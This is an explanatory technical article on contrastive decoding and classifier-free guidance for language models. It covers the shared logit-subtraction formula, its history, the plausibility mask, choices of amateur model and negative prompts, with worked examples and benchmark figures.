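# Contrastive decoding and negative-prompt guidance in language models

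## Choosing the next token and subtracting a second prediction

Contrastive decoding and classifier-free guidance are techniques for improving a language model's text as it is generated, without further training. At each step, both methods compute a better and a worse prediction of the next token and exaggerate the difference between them, which moves the text away from what the worse prediction makes likely. In contrastive decoding, the worse prediction comes from a smaller, weaker model. In classifier-free guidance, it comes from the same model without its prompt, or with a negative prompt, which is a text that makes the unwanted behaviour likely. Both methods combine the two predictions with the same one-line formula.

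### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes one number for every token in that vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, a raw score that can be negative and has no fixed scale. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

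If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that all tokens share. Papers on this subject therefore write their formulas in either logits or log-probabilities, and both give the same probabilities after softmax.

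The software then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The model supplies only the probabilities, and the rule for picking a token from them is called the decoding method. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

### Greedy decoding, beam search and sampling

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at every step. It is still widely used, and Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, that the standard programming interfaces to language models commonly offer it. Because it considers only one step at a time, it can miss a much more likely passage that starts with a slightly less likely token. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping a fixed number of partial texts, say 16, extending each of them, and retaining the 16 results with the highest total probability.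 It usually finds more likely passages than greedy decoding does, but it cannot guarantee the most likely one.

Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Dividing every logit by a temperature t before the softmax controls how random the draw is. In the three-token example, t = 0.5 sharpens the probabilities to 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, while t = 2 flattens them to 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. As t approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

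Most systems that sample also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely ones. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, p = 0.9 keeps the first two tokens and rescales their probabilities to 73.1% and 26.9%. Unlike a set with a fixed k, this set grows when many continuations are reasonable and can shrink to a single token when one token has nearly all the probability.

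### Why likely text repeats and sampled text drifts

Holtzman and colleagues found that a good model's most likely text is not its best text. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 762 million parameters, and counted how many ended in a loop, meaning a phrase repeated at least three times in a row. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of passages ended in a loop, and with beam search 28.94% did, compared with 0.28% for human text.

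The cause is a feedback loop. Each time a phrase recurs, the model assigns a higher probability to repeating it. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) explains that greedy decoding cannot escape this loop because it keeps only one candidate text and always chooses the most probable token, so the repetition continues until the software reaches its length limit.

Human text is on average much less probable, token for token, than the output of beam search, so the search is not failing to find better text that the model rates more highly. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model would be choosing, was 12.38 for human text and 1.48 for beam search. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, and so use words that a reader could not have predicted.

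Pure sampling errs in the other direction, with a perplexity of 22.73. Tens of thousands of tokens each have a tiny probability, but together they have an appreciable one. If the bad tokens among them held 2% of the probability at each step (an illustrative figure), a 200-token passage would have less than a 2% chance of avoiding them all. A single odd token can damage the rest of the passage, because the model must continue from it. In one of the paper's examples, pure sampling turns a news story about unicorns in the Andes into incoherent text about Bolivian cattle.

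Nucleus sampling does much better on both counts, with a perplexity of 13.13 and loops in 0.36% of passages. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) later offered some theoretical support by showing that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a true probability above zero. This guarantee is modest, since a possible token can still be a poor choice.

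The 2019 figures describe a raw text predictor, and chat models behave differently. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the effective number of continuations available to a model at each step. Alignment tuning, the additional training that turns a raw predictor into an assistant, typically cuts that number by a factor of two to five, and sometimes cuts it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. With so few plausible continuations, the choice of decoding method matters less.

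Models still loop, however. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) used problems from a high-school mathematics contest to test several open reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. All of them looped at low temperatures. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses, while the larger model whose outputs were used to train it barely looped. Within a family, smaller models looped more.

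Contrastive decoding uses this last pattern. If a weak model has the same faults as a strong one, only worse, then its predictions indicate where the faults lie. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which greedy search keeps repeating "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which are already in the text, and sampling may pick a nonsensical "Washington". The correct continuation, "1961", has a probability of only 0.1 under the strong model, but subtracting the weak model's prediction gives it the highest score.

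### The formula

Call the prediction to be strengthened the positive prediction, and the one to be subtracted the negative prediction. Then, for every token:

**new logit = (1 + β) × positive logit − β × negative logit**

The number β is the guidance strength. The formula also reads: positive logit + β × (positive logit − negative logit). At β = 0 the second prediction has no influence. In terms of probabilities, and before rescaling so that they add up to one:

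new probability ∝ positive probability × (positive probability ÷ negative probability)^β

*Coherence boosting* (Whitammer, Wang and Jojic, 2021) works through an example with β = 0.5. In a short dialogue, a speaker introduces herself as Natasha, is later asked her name again, and replies "My name is". Given the whole dialogue, the model ranks "Alex" first at 1.9%, with "Natasha" at 1.7%. Given only the end of the dialogue, "Natasha" falls to 0.0042%. The longer context makes "Natasha" about 400 times more likely, so the formula multiplies its probability by the square root of 400, or about 20. After rescaling, "Natasha" has a probability of 20.5% and "Alex" 2.2%.

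The two weights, 1 + β and −β, add up to one, so the penalty changes the result only where the two predictions differ.

Papers on classifier-free guidance write the same rule with a different letter. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, start from the negative prediction and take a step of size γ towards the positive one:

new logit = negative logit + γ × (positive logit − negative logit)

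Collecting terms gives γ × positive logit − (γ − 1) × negative logit. Substituting γ = 1 + β gives the formula above, so γ = 1.5 in one paper is the same setting as β = 0.5 in another. Ordinary decoding is therefore γ = 1, while γ = 0 would leave only the negative prediction.

The original contrastive decoding score looks different again. Li and colleagues rank tokens by a plain difference, the expert's log-probability minus the amateur's, where the expert is the strong model and the amateur the weak one. There is no β in it. To see the connection, divide the general formula by β:

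new logit ÷ β = (positive logit − negative logit) + positive logit ÷ β

Dividing every logit by the same positive number does not change the ranking of tokens. As β grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, leaving only the plain difference. The ratio of the weights is 3 to 1 when β = 0.5, 2 to 1 when β = 1, and 10 to 9 when β = 9, and it approaches 1 to 1 as β increases further. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), who brought the general formula to contrastive decoding in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out this limit.

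So the original method is the most extreme member of the family. Where the expert and amateur agree, every token scores zero, so the difference can't rank them. This is one reason the method also needs a plausibility mask, which removes tokens the expert rates as very unlikely. The match with the limit is exact only when the amateur runs at its normal temperature. In their GPT-2 experiments, Li and colleagues set the amateur's temperature to 0.5, which doubles its logits, and no positive β reproduces that.

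### Where the idea came from

Subtracting a second prediction was first used in neural text generation to make dialogue replies less dull. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) describes a dialogue model whose top reply to "What are you doing?", "what is your name" and "How old are you?" was always "I don't know". Such replies are likely after any message, so Li and colleagues scored each reply by its log-probability given the message, minus λ times its log-probability with no message. At λ = 1 this score measures the mutual information between message and reply, which is why the method is called mutual-information decoding.

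The subtracted term penalized fluent replies as well as generic ones, a problem the method has had ever since. Some of the highest-scoring replies were ungrammatical, mostly towards the end of long sentences. Li, Galley and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words.

In 2021, researchers began using a separate model for the negative prediction. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) trained one small model on toxic comments (the anti-expert) and another on harmless ones (the expert). They subtracted the anti-expert's logits from the expert's and added the difference to the logits of a third, general model. They also tried using the general model as the expert, which gives exactly the formula above. Coherence boosting, from the same year, needed no extra model because it took the negative prediction from the same model with most of the context removed. Contrastive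 decoding, introduced in 2022, also needed no special training because it used an ordinary small model from the same family as the large one.

Classifier-free guidance developed separately, in image generation. Diffusion models make images by removing noise step by step, and an earlier technique used a separate image classifier to steer them towards a label, such as a breed of dog. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) replaced the classifier by training one network to predict both with and without labels, which they dropped at random during training. At each step they took (1 + w) times the labelled prediction minus w times the unlabelled one, which traded variety for quality much as a low temperature does in text. Sanchez and colleagues applied the rule to language models in 2023. This required no special training, because a language model can continue a text with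 or without its prompt. They also allowed the subtracted prediction to use a negative prompt instead of no prompt, as image generators already did.

By then, researchers had connected the two lines of work. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) used the same formula to make models rely on a supplied document rather than on what they had memorized. It lists mutual-information decoding, coherence boosting, DExperts, contrastive decoding and image guidance as related methods.

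### A warning about symbols

Papers write the shared formula in different notation. The letter α causes the most confusion because it is the strength of the penalty in some papers and the threshold of the plausibility mask in others.

| Work | Strength of the penalty | Conversion | What α means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2015 | λ | λ = β ÷ (1 + β) | not used |
| Liu and colleagues, anti-expert only | α | α = β | strength |
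| Whitammer and colleagues, text generation | α | α = −β | strength, with the sign reversed |
| Ho and Salimans | w | w = β | a noise level, unrelated |
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | none | β → ∞ | mask |
| Sanchez and colleagues | γ | γ = 1 + β | not used |
| Shi and colleagues | α | α = β | strength |
| O'Brien and Lewis | β | none needed | mask |
| Wang and colleagues | α | α = β | strength |

The conversion for λ preserves the ranking of tokens but not the temperature, so it works for greedy decoding but needs an adjustment for sampling. γ does not always mean guidance strength either. In the 2015 dialogue paper, it means the number of words penalized and, a page later, a bonus on length. From here on, β is the guidance strength and α sets the mask. The α of 0.5 in Shi and colleagues is therefore a β of 0.5 here. The α of 0.1 in the 2022 contrastive decoding paper is still an α, and it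 excludes any token less than a tenth as likely as the expert model's most likely token.

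## Penalizing what a weaker model prefers

In the original version of contrastive decoding, Li and colleagues paired a large expert model with a much smaller amateur. Their experts were GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two models from Meta's OPT family, with 6.7 and 13 billion. The amateurs were the smallest GPT-2 and OPT models, with roughly 100 million parameters each.

### The algorithm step by step

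Given the first 32 words of a news article, an encyclopedia entry or a story, the procedure writes a continuation of 256 tokens. Each token takes five steps:

1. The expert processes the whole text so far and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
2. The amateur does the same, but its input contains only the last token of the prompt and the continuation written so far.
3. The plausibility mask removes every token whose probability under the expert is less than α times that of the expert's most likely token. Li and colleagues set α to 0.1 throughout.
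4. Each remaining token receives a score, which is the logarithm of its expert probability minus the logarithm of its amateur probability.
5. Beam search adds this score to the running total of each partial text and keeps the five texts with the highest totals.

Log-probabilities add across tokens, so the running total is the logarithm of how many times more likely the whole continuation is under the expert than under the amateur. Finding the continuation with the highest total would mean checking every one, so beam search is used to find a good approximation.

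Li and colleagues also tried sampling the next token from a softmax over the scores. With GPT-2 XL, this lowered the score on MAUVE, a measure of how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, from 0.92 to 0.85. Human judges preferred the text produced by search for coherence in 53.5% of comparisons and the sampled text in 42.4%. The sampled text was still reasonably good, and later work often uses sampling.

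### What the mask prevents

The score depends only on the ratio of two probabilities, so 30% against 10% gets the same score as three in a billion against one in a billion. This causes two opposite failures.

The first is that an absurd token can get the highest score. In the "Hawaii" example from the previous section, the expert gives the token "NetMessage" a probability of about 3 in a billion, and the amateur gives it about 8 in 100 trillion. Both probabilities are practically zero, and a difference between two numbers this small is mostly noise. But their ratio is in the tens of thousands, which gives "NetMessage" a score of 10.6, the highest of any token and far above the score of the correct "1961".

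The other failure is that an obvious token can lose to a wrong one. GPT-2 has no single token for "unicorn", so it writes the word as "unic" followed by "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the two predictions nearly cancel and "orn" gets a score of 0.0006. A wrong continuation will beat it if the expert gives that continuation even a slightly higher probability than the amateur does.

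The mask solves both problems because its threshold scales with the probability of the expert's top token. After "unic", the expert gives "orn" 99%, so at α = 0.1 the threshold is 9.9%. The other tokens share only 1%, so none can reach it, and "orn" is chosen despite its low score. At this α, the same happens whenever the expert gives one token more than about 91%. When the top token has only 2%, the threshold drops to 0.2% and several hundred tokens can survive, leaving the contrast with the amateur to rank them.

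Removing the mask makes the method fail. Without it, the MAUVE score of GPT-2 XL's continuations fell from 0.92 to 0.01, and their perplexity rose from 17.77 to about 200,000. Coherence, which Li and colleagues measured automatically as the similarity in meaning between prompt and continuation, fell from 0.69 to 0.23. Only diversity improved, from 0.89 to 1.0, because unrelated tokens never repeat a phrase.

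O'Brien and Lewis ran the opposite test, keeping the mask and removing the penalty, on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. For a single sampled answer, the mask alone helped by excluding unlikely tokens. With a majority vote over many sampled answers, the mask helped only when combined with the penalty. So the mask stops the penalty from promoting implausible tokens, but most of the gain under majority voting comes from the penalty.

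### The version with an adjustable penalty

The 2022 score has no direct way to weaken the penalty. O'Brien and Lewis replaced it with the general formula and kept the mask. They apply the mask directly to logits, keeping a token if its logit is no more than 2.3 below the highest one, because the logarithm of 0.1 is about −2.3. This keeps the same tokens as the original rule.

The expert's weight is 1 + β so that the two weights add up to one, which means that raising β does not in itself make the logits larger or smaller overall. A user can therefore set the strength of the penalty with β and the randomness of sampling with the temperature independently. O'Brien and Lewis used β = 0.5 and α = 0.1 by default, with greedy decoding instead of beam search.

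An example with a four-token vocabulary shows the effects of the penalty and the mask. The last two columns give the probabilities after contrastive decoding with β = 1.

| Token | Expert | Amateur | Expert ÷ amateur | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 14.7% | 24.8% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 36.9% | 62.6% |
| C | 0.19 | 0.1999 | 0.95 | 7.4% | 12.6% |
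| D | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 | 41.0% | removed |

Ordinary greedy decoding would choose A. At β = 1, the formula multiplies each expert probability by the ratio in the fourth column, which gives 0.357 for A, 0.900 for B, 0.181 for C and 1.000 for D. Dividing these by their sum, 2.438, gives the values in the column without the mask. D, which plays the role of "NetMessage" in this example, now has the highest probability at 41%, even though the expert assigns it a probability of only 1%.

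The mask sets a threshold of 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05. D falls below it and is removed, and B ranks first with 63%. The method is meant to promote tokens like B, to which the expert assigns a fairly high probability and the amateur a low one.

With a milder penalty, the mask matters less. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies D's probability by 10, the square root of 100, instead of by 100, so D gets only 8.1% and B wins without any mask. This fits O'Brien and Lewis's finding that the exact value of α makes little difference when β is below 1. Under the original score, which ranks tokens by the ratio alone, D would win by a wide margin without the mask. Even with the mask, A would come last, behind C, even though it is the expert's first choice.

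### How weak the amateur should be

A useful amateur makes the expert's mistakes more often than the expert does and lacks the expert's strengths. Li and colleagues tested this by pairing GPT-2 models of different sizes. Using the same model in both roles produced highly repetitive text, and an amateur larger than the expert also gave poor results. Quality improved as the expert became larger relative to the amateur, and the best pair was the largest expert with the smallest amateur.

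O'Brien and Lewis found the same pattern in mathematics, using Meta's LLaMA models from 2023. Their expert had 65 billion parameters (65B), and they changed only the amateur:

| Amateur for the 65B expert | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 51.0% |
| 1.5B | 56.8% |
| 7B, after 130 billion tokens of training | 57.0% |
| 7B, after 300 billion tokens of training | 56.8% |
| 7B, fully trained | 49.9% |

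Using the fully trained 7B model as the amateur makes the expert slightly worse, but the same model stopped about a tenth of the way through training works as well as the 1.5B amateur. Parameter count alone therefore doesn't determine how well an amateur works. The fully trained 7B model has learned some of the reasoning that the expert needs, so subtracting its prediction also removes part of that reasoning. O'Brien and Lewis did not tune the settings for the partially trained models, and they caution that the results may depend on the order of the training data.

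Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) ran into the same problem in *DoLa* when they used the fully trained LLaMA-7B as the amateur for three larger LLaMA models. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 51.2% to 44.0% for the 65B expert, from 33.8% to 28.4% for the 33B and from 16.7% to 9.1% for the 13B. The drop for the 65B expert is much larger than the one O'Brien and Lewis measured, probably because Chuang and colleagues used the original score, which has the strongest possible penalty.

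Newer models give less encouraging results, even with a small amateur. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (Zheng and Li, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on GSM8K. The model solved 90.67% of the problems with greedy decoding, 89.31% with a 0.6B amateur, and 88.62% with a 1.7B amateur. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the losses are not conclusive, but there is no sign of the gain that LLaMA showed. There is also little room for a gain, because the model already solves most of the problems. When Qwen3-1.7B was the expert and the 0.6B model the amateur, accuracy rose from 72.48% to 73.31%, a gain smaller than the standard error of either figure.

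Some tasks may offer no useful amateur. When Li and colleagues tried contrastive decoding on summarization, using a small model trained to summarize as the amateur, the summaries matched the human-written references less well than those from ordinary beam search. Their explanation is that even the small model's most likely summary is good, so the penalty falls on good text.

### Other ways to weaken the amateur

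An amateur can also be too weak. In the extreme case, it gives every token the same probability, so subtracting its prediction changes every score by the same amount and leaves the expert's ranking unchanged. Li and colleagues tried a slightly stronger amateur, a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two using counts of three-word sequences. They obtained a MAUVE score of just 0.73. The trigram model's errors are so crude that they have little in common with the expert's, so penalizing them does not remove the expert's faults.

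N-gram models do poorly as amateurs, except when their counts come from the text generated so far. Such an amateur gives high probability to phrases that have already appeared, so subtracting its log-probabilities discourages repetition. At a very low amateur temperature, this becomes the older rule that forbids the model from repeating a sequence of words.

The amateur's temperature changes how concentrated the penalty is. In the four-token example, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the amateur's probability for A from 70% to 91% and cuts B's from 10% to 1.9%. Under the original score, B's ratio then rises from 4 times A's to 29 times. A high temperature pushes the amateur towards the uniform prediction, so the output becomes repetitive again. Li and colleagues found that values from 0.5 to 1.0 worked well.

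Hiding most of the prompt from the amateur, as in step 2 of the algorithm, should favour continuations that stay connected to the prompt, but the evidence that this helps is weak. For coherence, judges preferred the version that hid most of the prompt in 42.4% of comparisons and the version whose amateur received the full prompt in 40.4%. For fluency, the figures were 36.4% and 35.4%.

### Why both models need the same vocabulary

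The formula subtracts the amateur's logit for each token from the expert's, so the two models must split text into the same tokens. Suppose the expert splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", while the amateur has a single token for the whole word. The amateur then has no logit for "unic" to subtract, and after "unic" it has to continue from a fragment that would rarely have appeared in its training. The two vocabularies must also have the same entries, not just the same size, because otherwise the software would subtract the score of one piece of text from that of another.

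In practice, this restricts the amateur to the expert's own family of models. O'Brien and Lewis chose Google's FLAN-T5 as the second family to test their method on, partly because its many sizes share one tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. With an 80-million-parameter amateur, the 11B model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 16.4% to 17.1% at β = 0.5 and to 17.4% at β = 1.

A model family may not include a suitable small model, or that model may not be public. Meta never released the weights of the 1.5B LLaMA amateur that O'Brien and Lewis used for their main results. Several groups have therefore tried to derive the amateur from the expert, which guarantees a shared vocabulary.

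### Using the expert's earlier layers

Each layer of a language model revises an internal vector, and an output step turns the final vector into logits. DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", applies the same output step to the vector from an earlier layer and uses the result as the negative prediction. It otherwise follows the original method, with the same log-ratio score and the same mask at α = 0.1. Chuang and colleagues also added a penalty on repeated tokens because they found that DoLa tended to repeat itself in long answers.

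Factual knowledge often enters a model's prediction only in the later layers. In one example, the model has to name the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia. "Seattle" has a similar probability in all layers, presumably because it fits the sentence grammatically, while "Olympia" becomes more likely only in the higher ones. Subtracting an early layer's prediction therefore favours "Olympia".

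For each token, DoLa compares the final layer's prediction with those from a set of candidate layers and picks the layer whose prediction differs most, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. In LLaMA-7B, predictions of names and dates kept changing up to the last few layers, whereas predictions of words such as "was" and "the" were settled by the middle layers. Picking a layer at random gave worse results than ordinary decoding.

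Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four sizes of LLaMA. GSM8K accuracy rose by 1.3 to 2.8 points on the three larger models and fell by 0.3 points on the 7B model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose by 12 to 17 points. DoLa did not make a small GPT-2 model more factual. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the method needs a model large enough to store different kinds of knowledge in different layers.

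Later tests support this doubt about small models. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Zheng and Li found that DoLa cut the score of Qwen3-1.7B from 40.24% to 20.73%. Adding the repetition penalty raised it only to 28.05%. Qwen3-8B scored 66.46% with DoLa and 63.41% with greedy decoding, a difference smaller than the standard error.

### Removing layers from a copy of the expert

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, found a more basic problem with early layers, whose predictions can be close to uniform. They measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's predictions, or how evenly the probability is spread, on 1,000 trivia questions. The full model averaged 1.37, which corresponds to about 4 equally likely tokens. The layers that DoLa selected averaged 11.75, which corresponds to about 127,000 tokens, nearly the model's entire vocabulary. On average, fewer than one of the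 full model's 25 most likely tokens was also in the early layer's top 25.

This is almost the uniform amateur described above, so subtracting it can hardly change the ranking. Where DoLa does alter this model's answers, some of the effect may come from its repetition penalty. Yu and colleagues attribute the flatness to skipping the upper layers, which partly serve to sharpen predictions formed lower down.

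PruneCD instead skips a few middle layers and runs the rest, including the top ones. The resulting amateur is damaged but still makes definite predictions. In the same test, an amateur with eight layers skipped had an entropy of 2.27, equivalent to a uniform choice among about 10 tokens, and shared an average of 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model.

Yu and colleagues remove one layer at a time and measure how far accuracy falls on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. The amateur then skips the layers whose removal lowered accuracy the most. For a 32-layer model, this takes at most 32 evaluations, while checking every set of four layers would take 35,960. They select the layers once, in advance, then run the full and pruned versions in the same batch.

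The method raised GSM8K accuracy on all three Llama models in the main tests: from 77.18% to 81.43% on the 8B, from 66.03% to 70.58% on the 3B and from 35.86% to 39.04% on the 1B. DoLa gained a point or less on each. The method's GSM8K gains are the most convincing results for any of the substitutes, partly because the layers were chosen on a quite different task. Its gains on TruthfulQA are less convincing because part of that benchmark was used to choose the layers. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the 8B model improved by only half a point, from 67.00% to 67.49%. The results also don't cover models larger than 8 billion parameters.

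### Hiding the most recent tokens

Zheng and Li's Temporal Guidance compares the normal prediction of the next token with an amateur prediction made without the latest token or tokens. The main version withholds just one. Li and colleagues instead shortened the context from the other end, giving their amateur the recent text but not the prompt. Without the latest token, an amateur still has the topic but not the immediately preceding wording, so it tends to predict generic, frequent tokens.

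An ordinary language model predicts only the next token, so Zheng and Li train a small additional network, the projector, to predict two tokens ahead. The projector takes the model's internal vector from the previous step and uses the model's own output step to make the prediction. The model itself stays unchanged. The projector adds little computation when generating text, but it requires training, and one of contrastive decoding's original attractions was that it needed none.

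Zheng and Li use the general formula with the usual mask. On Qwen3-1.7B, a strength of β = 0.2 raised GSM8K accuracy from 72.48% to 75.51%, a gain of about two and a half times the standard error of 1.2 points. The gains were smaller on the other models. Llama-3.2-3B went from 32.60% to 34.04% at β = 0.1, but only to 32.75% at β = 0.2. On Qwen3-8B, the best of five strengths reached 91.05%, compared with 90.67% for greedy decoding, and three of the five scored slightly below greedy. Choosing the best setting after seeing the results also favours the method. Temporal Guidance did not collapse on small models as DoLa did, but any benefit for a model that already does well is too small to detect in these tests.

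The survey by Wang and colleagues lists two more ways to weaken the expert. One contrasts strong and weak selections of sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its sub-networks for each token. The other switches off the attention heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, so that the weakened copy is more likely to invent facts.

### Several amateurs at once

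A single amateur may show only some of the expert's faults. *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela, 2025) therefore combines several amateurs in one of two ways. The first subtracts the average of the amateurs' log-probabilities from the expert's. The second penalizes a token in proportion to the number of amateurs that rank it among their top choices.

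Sen and colleagues report steady gains that level off at three amateurs. With one, two and three amateurs, MAUVE was 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, and coherence was 0.51, 0.55 and 0.57. Replacing one of the three with a model trained on informal text raised a score for formal style from 0.74 to 0.81, and a model trained on toxic text raised it to 0.83. This applies the same principle as the toxic anti-expert in *DExperts*, but within a set of general amateurs.

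The evidence for this method is weak. The experiments cover only GPT-2 and OPT, which were already old in 2025. Sen and colleagues say they copied Li and colleagues' setup, but their figures for the existing methods are very different. For contrastive decoding on news text, they report a diversity of 0.65, while Li and colleagues found 0.92 with GPT-2 XL and 0.94 with OPT-13B.

The strength of the penalty is also puzzling. Sen and colleagues multiply the amateurs' log-probabilities by 0.1, the value that Li and colleagues used for the mask. The original method multiplies them by 1, so the single-amateur baseline is much milder than the method it is supposed to represent. With the counting rule, a weight of 0.1 means that even a token favoured by every amateur keeps 90% of its probability relative to a token favoured by none. It is hard to see how so slight a penalty could produce the reported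 rise in coherence, from 0.49 without the counting rule to 0.57 with it.

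## Penalizing what a negative prompt makes likely

Classifier-free guidance takes both predictions from the same model, so the vocabularies match and no separate, weaker model is needed. The hard part is finding a second prompt that makes the model worse in the right way.

### The model as its own classifier

Sanchez and colleagues derive the method from the older technique of steering a generator with a classifier. Let c be the prompt and w a possible continuation. Someone who wants text that fits the prompt closely could train a classifier to estimate P(c | w), the probability that the prompt was c given the text w, and then favour texts that score well:

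guided probability of w ∝ P(w) × P(c | w)^γ

P(w) is the language model's probability for the text without any prompt, and it keeps the text fluent. The exponent γ sets the classifier's weight. At γ = 1, by Bayes' rule, the right-hand side gives the ordinary prompted probability, P(w | c). When γ is above 1, the prompt has more influence than in normal generation.

A separate classifier is unnecessary because Bayes' rule also gives

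P(c | w) = P(w | c) × P(c) ÷ P(w)

P(c) is the same for every continuation, so it has no effect on the comparison. The other two terms are probabilities that a language model already computes, one with the prompt and one without. If a prompt makes a text more likely, then that text is evidence for the prompt. Substituting this into the first formula gives

**guided probability of w ∝ P(w | c)^γ ÷ P(w)^(γ − 1)**

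Taking logarithms and writing 1 + β for γ turns this into the general formula for subtracting a second prediction.

Suppose a user asks for a sad reply in the prompt. The word "Alas" has a probability of 2% with the prompt and 0.1% without it, while "The" has 10% in both cases. The prompt makes "Alas" 20 times as likely and doesn't change the probability of "The". At γ = 2, the weight of "Alas" is 0.02 × 20 = 0.40 and that of "The" is 0.10 × 1 = 0.10, so "Alas" goes from a fifth as likely as "The" to four times as likely.

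The derivation concerns whole texts, but the software applies it one token at a time and rescales the probabilities at every step, so the method is an approximation. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) notes that, in the classifier version, normalizing over a single token only takes a sum over the vocabulary, while normalizing over a full sequence requires additional machinery. The token-by-token version cannot lower the probability of a word that fits the prompt well now but leads to sentences that fit it badly.

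### Replacing the empty prompt

In the γ form of the formula, the starting point is the unprompted prediction. Sanchez and colleagues note that it can instead be any prediction that the user wants to move away from, including one made with a negative prompt, written c̄:

guided probability of w ∝ P(w | c)^γ ÷ P(w | c̄)^(γ − 1)

By Bayes' rule, the ratio P(w | c) ÷ P(w | c̄) is proportional to the odds that the text came from the wanted prompt rather than the negative one. The implicit classifier now distinguishes between these two prompts. Anything the prompts share affects both predictions, so its effect largely cancels in the ratio.

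Sanchez and colleagues used a negative prompt to change the tone of GPT4All-J, a small open chat model. Its default system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, ended with "decide which and write an appropriate response". They replaced "appropriate" with "sad" in the positive prompt and used the unedited default as the negative prompt. Because the two prompts differ by one word, the subtraction mainly amplifies the sadness. With an empty negative prompt, it would also have amplified the effects of the rest of the system prompt. Human judges found that the guided replies followed the edited prompts better.

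A negative prompt has to describe the unwanted result as if the user wanted it. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from image generation, where the prompt "A gentleman with a cane from the 1800s without a mustache" almost always produces a man with a mustache because the part of the system that reads the prompt handles negation poorly. The remedy is to enter "A mustache" as the negative prompt. Entering "no mustache" would be a double negative, and a system that handled negation correctly would push the image towards a mustache.

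### Why language models need no extra training

An image generator receives its label or caption through a separate input. If every training image has one, the network never learns what to predict when that input is empty. Ho and Salimans therefore replaced labels with a null token at random during training. *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) adds that the decision to drop the label must not depend on the image. The examples without labels then represent the whole training set, and the network learns what images look like in general.

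In a language model that generates text from left to right, the prompt is the first part of the text. Training uses stretches of limited length, many of which start in the middle of a document, so the model learns to continue a passage without the text that preceded it. Deleting the prompt therefore gives the model an input much like those used in training.

The model needs at least one token to start from, even in the unprompted run. In their tests on standard benchmarks, Sanchez and colleagues kept only the last token of the prompt for this run.

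Diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds, can use the same guidance formula, but they need special training even though they work with text. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* describes training them by randomly dropping the condition, as Ho and Salimans did with their image network.

### One step of generation

Generating an answer with a negative prompt works as follows:

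1. The software builds two contexts. One contains the wanted system prompt and the user's message, and the other contains the negative prompt and the same message.
2. The model processes each context and stores its intermediate results in a cache, which saves it from processing the earlier text again for every new token. Each context needs its own cache, because the results for a token depend on all the text before it.
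3. The model computes one set of logits for the next token in each context.
4. The software combines the two sets with the guidance formula and turns the result into a single distribution.
5. It picks one token from this distribution.
6. It appends that token to both contexts and returns to step 3.

The second run roughly doubles the computation, but both runs use the same copy of the model's weights, so the extra memory goes to the second cache.

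Because of step 6, the negative run never writes its own answer. If the chosen word is "Alas", the model has to continue from "Alas" in both contexts, even though the negative prompt made that word unlikely. The predictions stay comparable because they are always for the next word of the same text. However, the growing answer also gives the negative run information that only the positive prompt contained at first. After several plainly sad sentences, the model will tend to continue in a sad tone under either prompt, so the difference between the predictions should shrink.

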